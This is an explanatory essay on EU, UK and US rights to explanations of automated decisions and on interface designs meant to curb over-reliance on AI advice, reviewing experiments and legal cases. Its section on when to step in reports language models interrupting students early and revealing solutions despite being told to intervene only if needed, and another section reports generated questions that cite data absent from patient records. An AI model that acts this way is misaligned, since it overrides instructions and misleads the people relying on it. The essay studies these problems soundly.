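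The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation rather than a plausible account that a chatbot wrote afterwards. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, reports that courts in Amsterdam and Austria had previously required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors in their systems. General weights can mislead an applicant. For example, income might carry half the weight in a model overall, while one person's refusal depended on their credit history.

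Companies also can't withhold an explanation just by calling it a trade secret. They have to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

American lenders have had a similar duty for decades. They must give applicants the "principal reasons" for refusing credit, and saying that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the official guidance on credit scoring, which says the reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored" and must include every principal one. In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the duty applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms.

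### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

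The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. Górski concludes that the article doesn't cover credit scoring, because the EU's Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. Since 20 November 2026, that right has applied whenever automated processing is "involved" in the assessment, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee make the final decision.

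Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help these people stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

This is close to a legal definition of good oversight, but Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors the overseers should catch. In one experiment on reliance, people accepted 60% of wrong advice. An office whose reviewers did the same could still have trained staff, a clear screen and a working override button.

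These duties don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It also changed the duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

| EU duty | What it covers | Applies from |
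|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Significant decisions by software alone | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 (explanations) | Significant decisions based on high-risk AI | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments involving automated processing | 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | High-risk uses such as hiring and benefits | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
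| AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The regulation doesn't postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the AI Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. The right to an explanation therefore seems to apply already, but it may have little practical effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk yet.

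The Act also exempts high-risk systems that a company starts using before the postponed date, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could introduce a hiring system in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and perhaps never owe rejected applicants an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

### British law when an official signs the decision

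Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has set the safeguards for significant automated decisions. An organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and challenge it, and have a human step in if they ask. But Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards don't apply if a human is meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influences the outcome.

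Suppose software in two welfare offices makes the same mistake about two claimants. In one office, the software sends the refusal itself. In the other, an official reads the file, sees the recommendation to refuse and agrees with it. Only the first claimant has the rights in Article 22C, although the second may be able to appeal under benefits law. The official may be genuinely involved in the decision and still miss the mistake.

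Huq argues that an older rule can fill this gap for public authorities. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep the schools, and the education secretary ordered it to carry out its predecessor's plan to replace them. He doubted the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether the minister had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help, and he lost the case.

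On Huq's view, an authority that relies heavily on AI must inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. The more it relies on the system, the more it should inquire. A welfare office might need to know how often its system wrongly refuses people, or how old the system's employment records are. If the office never asked, a court could find its decisions unlawful even though an official had signed each one.

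The duty is seriously limited, however, because authorities decide for themselves how much to inquire, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. In a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court said that further inquiries are not legally required just because they would be sensible or desirable. They are required only if the missing information is so important that deciding without it would be irrational.

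The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because information about a system's reliability becomes more important as an authority relies more on the system.

Huq's argument works best against an authority that has done no testing. Suppose instead that the office has a developer's report showing 95% accuracy in another city. Testing the system on local claimants would be sensible, since accuracy can vary from place to place, but a court might well decide that relying on the report wasn't irrational. The duty also doesn't protect a bank's customers, because it binds only public authorities. A claimant who wins may get only a new decision, which could be the same as the old one.

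### Whether a lawful explanation can reveal a mistake

An explanation can meet the legal requirements without helping anyone prove that a decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes between changing one's circumstances to get a better decision and showing that the existing decision was a mistake. Vredenburgh's right to an explanation is meant to help people do both. But the Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which is much more useful for planning a new application than for overturning a refusal.

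Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns €2,000 a month and tells her it would have approved her at €2,050. She objects that €50 can't make that much difference to whether someone repays. If she is right that both cases deserve the same answer, the bank is wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be approving people who earn €2,050, in which case the bank was right to refuse her.

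Freiesleben and colleagues show that other common explanation methods have the same weakness. LIME, for example, estimates how each detail affected the prediction for people similar to the applicant. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which would suggest that the model was wrong about someone in a similar position, but she could still be a bad risk.

Even for planning, these explanations can mislead. An applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with €3,000 in the bank may assume that any higher balance would also be enough. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), such inferences are invalid for models with complex decision rules. A model of this kind might approve her with €3,000 and refuse her with €3,500. The paper proposes that each explanation come with a card stating what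 people can safely conclude from it.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people need different evidence to overturn a decision. A person might show that the system used incorrect data about them and would have decided differently with the right data. They might also present evidence that the system did not use. For example, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, she could produce early drafts of it.

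Another kind of evidence comes from comparing models. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as which random numbers to start from, and equally good models can disagree about individuals. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, of which 60 would refuse an applicant and 40 would approve her. If her data justify approval, 60 models are wrong about her, and if they justify refusal, 40 are wrong. A model chosen at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her:

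chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing)

Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to tell people how much the models disagree about their case. A split like this is a good reason for the bank to review her application, but it doesn't mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. The 40% is the chance that a model picked at random would approve her, and if her data justify refusal, every model that refused her was right.

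Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to these kinds of evidence. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment should help most with incorrect data, because it requires companies to tell people which data they used. A claimant whose records still listed a job at a closed factory could spot the error immediately. Where Article 22 gives people the right to express their point of view, they can use that right to present new evidence. But neither article clearly requires a bank to train 99 more models.

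Górski thinks technical explanations give consumers so little they can use that the right to them risks becoming a "regulatory fiction". He proposes that lenders instead justify their decisions by setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them. He points out that we expect judges to give reasons, not to report which of their neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert also can't justify a ruling just by citing the expert's conclusion, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a credit score.

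A justification like this would be easier to challenge than a list of weights, but it could also hide the real reason for a decision, as the bank's explanation did when it left out the applicant's sex. The American rules are meant to prevent this by requiring lenders to give the reasons they actually used. Applicants need Górski's kind of justification to judge whether the stated reasons were good enough, and a faithful explanation to know whether those were the real reasons.

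*An Uninterpretable Right* is more pessimistic. It argues that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning don't match. This seems too sweeping. Someone who learns that a company relied on a wrong address or a debt they had already paid can challenge the decision without understanding how the machine reasons.

### When human review protects a flawed system

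In 2022, the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can also make flawed systems seem acceptable, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer instead of the managers who bought the system.

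An American sentencing case shows how this can happen. COMPAS is a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and its developer kept its workings secret. According to Górski, the courts accepted this secrecy because the sentence had a separate rationale. But if the score influenced the judge, that rationale may not have been entirely separate from it. In the Netherlands, opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families who claimed childcare benefits. Officials were involved there too, but Górski writes that the authorities deferred to the results because the "computer said so".

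If an agency is going to use a system anyway, removing the human reviewer could leave people worse off, as supporters of human review can point out. But Green is also concerned with whether the agency should have adopted the system. The promise of human review may persuade a legislature to allow a system it would otherwise reject.

Reviewers can listen to the person affected and consider evidence that the system never had, such as a student's drafts, so they don't have to find errors from the system's answer alone. This kind of review requires time and the authority to change the decision, so it suits appeals better than a quick check of every case.

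Green proposes that before agencies adopt a system, they should have to justify it and then submit it for public approval. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned human oversight works. Critics could object that agencies' existing procedures have never had to pass such a test. If officials working alone wrongly refuse 15% of eligible claimants, and officials using a poorly supervised system wrongly refuse 10%, delaying the system would leave more people without money. But an agency can make that argument only if it has measured both error rates, and Green's proposal would give it a reason to measure them.

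## Interface designs that make people reason

The AI Act will require developers to help reviewers stay aware that they may rely too much on a high-risk system, but it doesn't say which designs achieve this. Researchers have tried delaying the AI's answer, replacing it with a question or a list of evidence, and explaining where the user is likely to go wrong. Most of their experiments test only the decisions people make with the AI's help.

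### Making people wait, ask or answer first

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Hospitals already used checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

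A simulated AI suggested swaps and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

The researchers tried three forcing designs. In the first, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In the second, they answered first and could then revise. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image. Other participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, or had no AI.

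| Share of questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best swap chosen, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best swap chosen, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing clearly helped people reject the wrong ingredient. But on the same questions, people without AI did much better than people with any of the designs, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The three designs didn't differ significantly, so an employer can't use this experiment to choose between them.

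Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion at once and 67% of the time with forcing. This loss offset most of the accuracy they gained when the AI was wrong. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 80% of the time. The five-point loss is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but it would be expected if forcing makes people a little more doubtful of all advice.

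The evidence that users dislike the designs that work best is weaker than citations of this experiment often suggest. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, for example, reports that participants disliked the interventions. But on a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI will tend to follow its mistakes whatever the design, so this correlation doesn't show that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective.

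The researchers also compared people by Need for Cognition, a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half, though the second rise could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may widen the gap between the two groups. But both halves got much better at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring half. The researchers also base their warning mostly on separate tests of each half, which don't show that one half gained more than the other.

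Forcing designs don't always reduce over-reliance. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs were least effective for people who scored low on Need for Cognition, which gives some support to the warning about unequal benefits.

Making people do more of the work can also backfire if it makes the answer harder to check. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which show some of the reasoning and leave the user to fill in the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewest with full explanations. This fits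 the view that people check more when checking is easy. Someone shown only half of a path, for example, has to find the rest before adding up its length.

Forcing also takes time. A 30-second wait on each of a hundred cases would take up 50 minutes of an official's day. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva told Communications of the ACM that professionals may put up with such friction when the stakes are high, but that consumers usually abandon systems that require effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to change the decision for the better. That would save time, but the office would need to predict which cases those are. It could use the AI's confidence to choose them, but it would then miss the cases where the AI is confidently wrong.

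### Questions in place of statements

An AI can also turn its explanation into a question. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that says a patient has flu because of a headache. The system could instead ask, "If the patient has a headache, does it follow that they have the flu?" The doctor then has to reason about what else could cause the headache.

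Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got an AI's explanation, some got the relevant information phrased as a question, and some got no feedback. Those who got questions were better at recognising flawed arguments than either other group. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, they also wanted more information before making up their minds.

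Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of guidance for developers, gives an example from the experiment. The argument is that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity, because a British equality law was repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one law means that other government actions would fail too.

That question nearly gives away the answer, because it points to the exact step where the argument fails and the words "does it follow" suggest that the answer is no. Such phrasing could also make people suspicious of sound arguments, and the improvement that Danry and colleagues report is for flawed ones. The AI they compared it with was also always correct, so the experiment shows that a good question can work better than a good explanation. It doesn't show that questions protect people from an AI that is wrong, and a system that has misunderstood an argument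 will ask about the wrong step.

Questions did less well in a small experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 problems three times each, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion plus one of six aids. Accuracy improved significantly for the 18 people who saw confidence levels (p = 0.004) but not for the 18 who saw AI-generated questions (p = 0.30). They calculate that the questions gave people the most information to process, and they suggest that this overloaded them. However, groups of 18 are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and people had already answered each problem twice before seeing the AI's questions.

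Experts may already have considered the questions that an interface displays. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a prototype that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work and displays a question next to the predictions. The specialists mostly doubted that the questions would help them, because they already considered factors such as earlier operations. They thought the questions might be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for new doctors. For instance, the software counts any previous surgery against a further operation, but a doctor might ignore surgery from 20 years ago. A question about when the surgery took place would remind the doctor to consider this.

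Another of the prototype's questions shows how this design could damage causal reasoning. The question is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", with a note that this would raise the expected effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%. Those figures only describe how the prediction would change. Patients who expect to recover may do better because they are already less ill, in which case making a pessimistic patient more hopeful wouldn't make the surgery more effective. Assuming that it would is the same mistake as advising Tom to rent a penthouse to get a higher salary. Phrasing the suggestion as a question makes the mistake harder to notice, because the doctor is thinking about how to change the patient's mind.

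Generating questions with a language model adds another risk. When Fischer and colleagues tried this, a few of the questions mentioned measurements, such as haemoglobin levels, that weren't in the patient data.

### Explanations that start from the user's mistake

Most explanations give reasons for the AI's answer without addressing what the user believes. For example, a student working out 5/6 − 1/3 might subtract the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately and get 4/3. An ordinary explanation would just show the correct method. A contrastive explanation would tell the student what was wrong with their method: the answer is 1/2 and not 4/3 because sixths and thirds are pieces of different sizes and can't be subtracted until they match.

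*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that predicts what a person would probably choose and explains how the AI's choice differs. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's independent decisions more than ordinary one-sided explanations did, without reducing the accuracy of decisions they made with the AI.

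This result is encouraging because the study measured unaided skill, and people gained that skill while still being given the answer. In the nutrition experiments, people learned little from ordinary explanations shown next to a recommendation. An explanation aimed at a likely mistake may hold their attention better, since it contradicts something they were about to do. But a one-sided explanation is a fairly weak baseline, and the result doesn't show that people learn more this way than by practising alone.

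The design also depends on predicting the user's mistake correctly. This is easiest in subjects like school maths, where teachers know the common errors. An experienced loan officer who doubts a recommendation for an unusual reason would see a rebuttal of a belief he doesn't hold.

Another option is to ask people what they think. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ExtendAI, which has people write down their reasons for an investment decision and then comments on them. Participants also used an AI that only recommended investments. ExtendAI fitted better with how people were already making the decision and led to slightly better outcomes, but it took more effort and gave people fewer new ideas. That last drawback matters when the user has missed something entirely. A councillor who writes that B has the better placement rate might get helpful comments on how the programmes measured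 placements, but none about work experience.

### Evidence without a recommendation

All the forcing designs still end with an AI recommendation that the user accepts or rejects. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes dropping the recommendation. In his approach, called evaluative AI, the user picks a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The user repeats this for other answers, then chooses between them.

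*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for photographs of skin. A user can select each possible diagnosis in turn and see which features of the image support it and which count against it. The tool measures the strength of each piece of evidence by comparing how likely it is if the diagnosis is right with how likely it is if the diagnosis is wrong:

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | diagnosis) / P(feature | not that diagnosis) ]

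In an invented example, an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other spots. The ratio is 3, so the logarithm is positive and the border counts in favour of melanoma. An even colour appears in 10% of melanomas and 40% of other spots, which gives a ratio of 1/4 and a negative logarithm. If the two features are otherwise unrelated, a spot with both has a combined ratio of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, which counts slightly against melanoma. A doctor shown only "not melanoma" would not know that the evidence was nearly balanced.

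Tests of this approach have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when given evidence for and against each option than when given a recommendation or an explanation alone. They also relied on the AI less, though they were slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. But *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions, and its participants paid little attention to the evidence. Fischer and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cabitza and colleagues in which this kind of evidence did little to improve the accuracy of doctors' diagnoses. The doctors valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their final decisions, but greater confidence isn't obviously an improvement when accuracy rises so little.

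The results may be weak because people can turn the evidence back into a recommendation. If one diagnosis has four points in its favour and another has one, a hurried user can pick the longer list without reading either. Removing the recommendation also has a drawback when the AI is very accurate, because users must work out an answer that the system could have given them.

The weights also describe associations, not causes. That is enough for diagnosis, where the doctor wants to know which disease is present, but choosing a treatment or a job-training programme requires evidence about what each option would do.

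### When to step in

Even a good hint can do harm if it comes before the person has had time to think. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured when language models choose to help. A small model played a student and wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 maths problems, programming errors and brain teasers. Four larger models, including GPT-5.2, played the teacher. They read the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once.

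The teacher models interrupted on 90% of the problems, after reading an average of 18% of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Telling the models to step in only if truly necessary made little difference.

Fifty people also played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers.

| On the same 30 brain teasers | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
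| How often they stepped in | 74% | 94% |
| How much of the reasoning they read first | 74% | 24% |
| How often they stepped in when the student would have been right | 37% | 72% |
| Messages that gave the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages that came close to giving it | 30% | 45% |

People waited much longer than the models and revealed less. They sometimes used their message to confirm that the student was on the right track, which the models never did.

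Early help is sometimes justified. The student would have got 24 of these 30 teasers wrong, so a teacher who stepped in every time would usually have been right to do so. Across all the problems, 25.5% of the models' interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% did the reverse. The interruptions didn't help the student with related problems later, but the student was a language model, so this is weak evidence about whether people would have learned. OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5.2, and they may behave differently.

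The models did hold back when Teo and colleagues gave them all of a student's reasoning and told them whether the final answer was right. They then interrupted fewer than 3% of the students who would have succeeded without help. A simple remedy is to let people finish before the AI responds, as in the forcing design where they answer first. But answering first didn't produce measurable learning in the nutrition experiments, so the AI's response matters too.

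### Showing what causes what

Unlike these designs, the one Hattab (2026) proposes in *Human Agency, Causality, and the Human Computer Interface in High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence* requires the AI to have information about causes. He begins with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen displayed "Malfunction 54" without explanation, and operators who were used to minor faults carried on with the treatment.

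His Causal-Agency Framework has three layers. The first models what causes what and how uncertain each conclusion is, so that it can estimate P(y | do(x)) as well as P(y | x). The second turns the results into statements such as "to change this outcome, you must intervene on A", and adds a warning if the case is unlike those the system has processed before. The third is a screen where users can overrule the system, tell it to ignore a factor, add information or run it again with their own hypothesis.

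A screen like this would suit the back-pain clinic because it would have to show whether a patient's expectations cause recovery or only predict it. But Hattab reports no test with users, and the first layer may be impossible to build in many fields. He acknowledges that current methods can't handle causes across all clinical settings, and that ordinary records often lack the information needed to rule out hidden factors. The screen could then show "causal mirages", which would be worse than a plain prediction because users would wrongly believe they knew what would happen if they acted.

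Accurate causal information can also make decisions worse, as a diagram about weight gain did in a study by Zheng and colleagues. But that diagram was fixed, and people might do better with a model they can change and rerun. A fair test would give some people Hattab's controls and others only a prediction, then ask everyone to choose an action in a new case without help.

### Study modes and company rules

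AI companies have started to offer some of these designs. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini, and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. All three use questions and hints to lead students through a problem instead of giving the answer straight away.

Independent trials of these study modes are hard to find. The GPT Tutor experiment and the Tennessee trial tested other tutors, with modest results. Students can also easily switch off a study mode, so it may help least those who most want the answer, as with the help button in the chess course.

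Companies also publish rules about when a model should encourage people to think for themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, while someone who has said they want to improve should get one. This distinction is sensible, but the model has to guess which kind of person it is talking to. An official who reviews benefit claims may also be required to think for himself, whether or not he wants to.

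Microsoft recommends that developers consider showing questions next to AI output, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with the people who will use the system. Testing is good advice because these designs have often worked in one experiment and failed in another.

### Two screens for the council

The council that had to choose between two job-training programmes got only the answer "B". A system that asks questions could have shown this instead:

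> Programme B found work for 72% of its participants, and programme A for 58%. Four in five people in B had work experience, compared with one in five in A. If B placed more of its own participants, does it follow that B would place more of this town's unemployed?

A councillor has to infer that B may have had an easier group to place. That is enough to stop the council from funding B based on the totals, but not enough to choose A, because the screen doesn't show how each programme did with similar people. The councillor has to ask for those figures, and a busy one may conclude that the evidence is unclear and vote for B anyway.

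An evaluative screen would give the figures and make no recommendation:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | Placed more people with experience (90% vs 80%) and more without it (50% vs 40%) | Placed fewer people overall (58% vs 72%) |
| Fund B | Placed more people overall (72% vs 58%) | Placed fewer people with experience and fewer without it |

This contains everything in the original records, but it is harder for the councillor to use, because they have to work out how B can win overall but lose in both groups. A councillor might give up and count the points, which favour A by two to one. A is the right choice here, but the count is a bad reason to choose it, because A would be the wrong choice if "work experience" meant placements that the programmes had arranged themselves.

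Both screens also depend on someone thinking to split the records by work experience. A system that ranked the programmes only by their totals couldn't have produced either screen, and neither design would reveal a difference that nobody had recorded. Much of the causal reasoning therefore happens before the council sees the screen, and the councillors can check only the part it shows them.

The evaluative screen would be better with a question underneath: "Did participants have their work experience before they enrolled?" The answer isn't in the figures, but a councillor could find out by phoning the two programmes.
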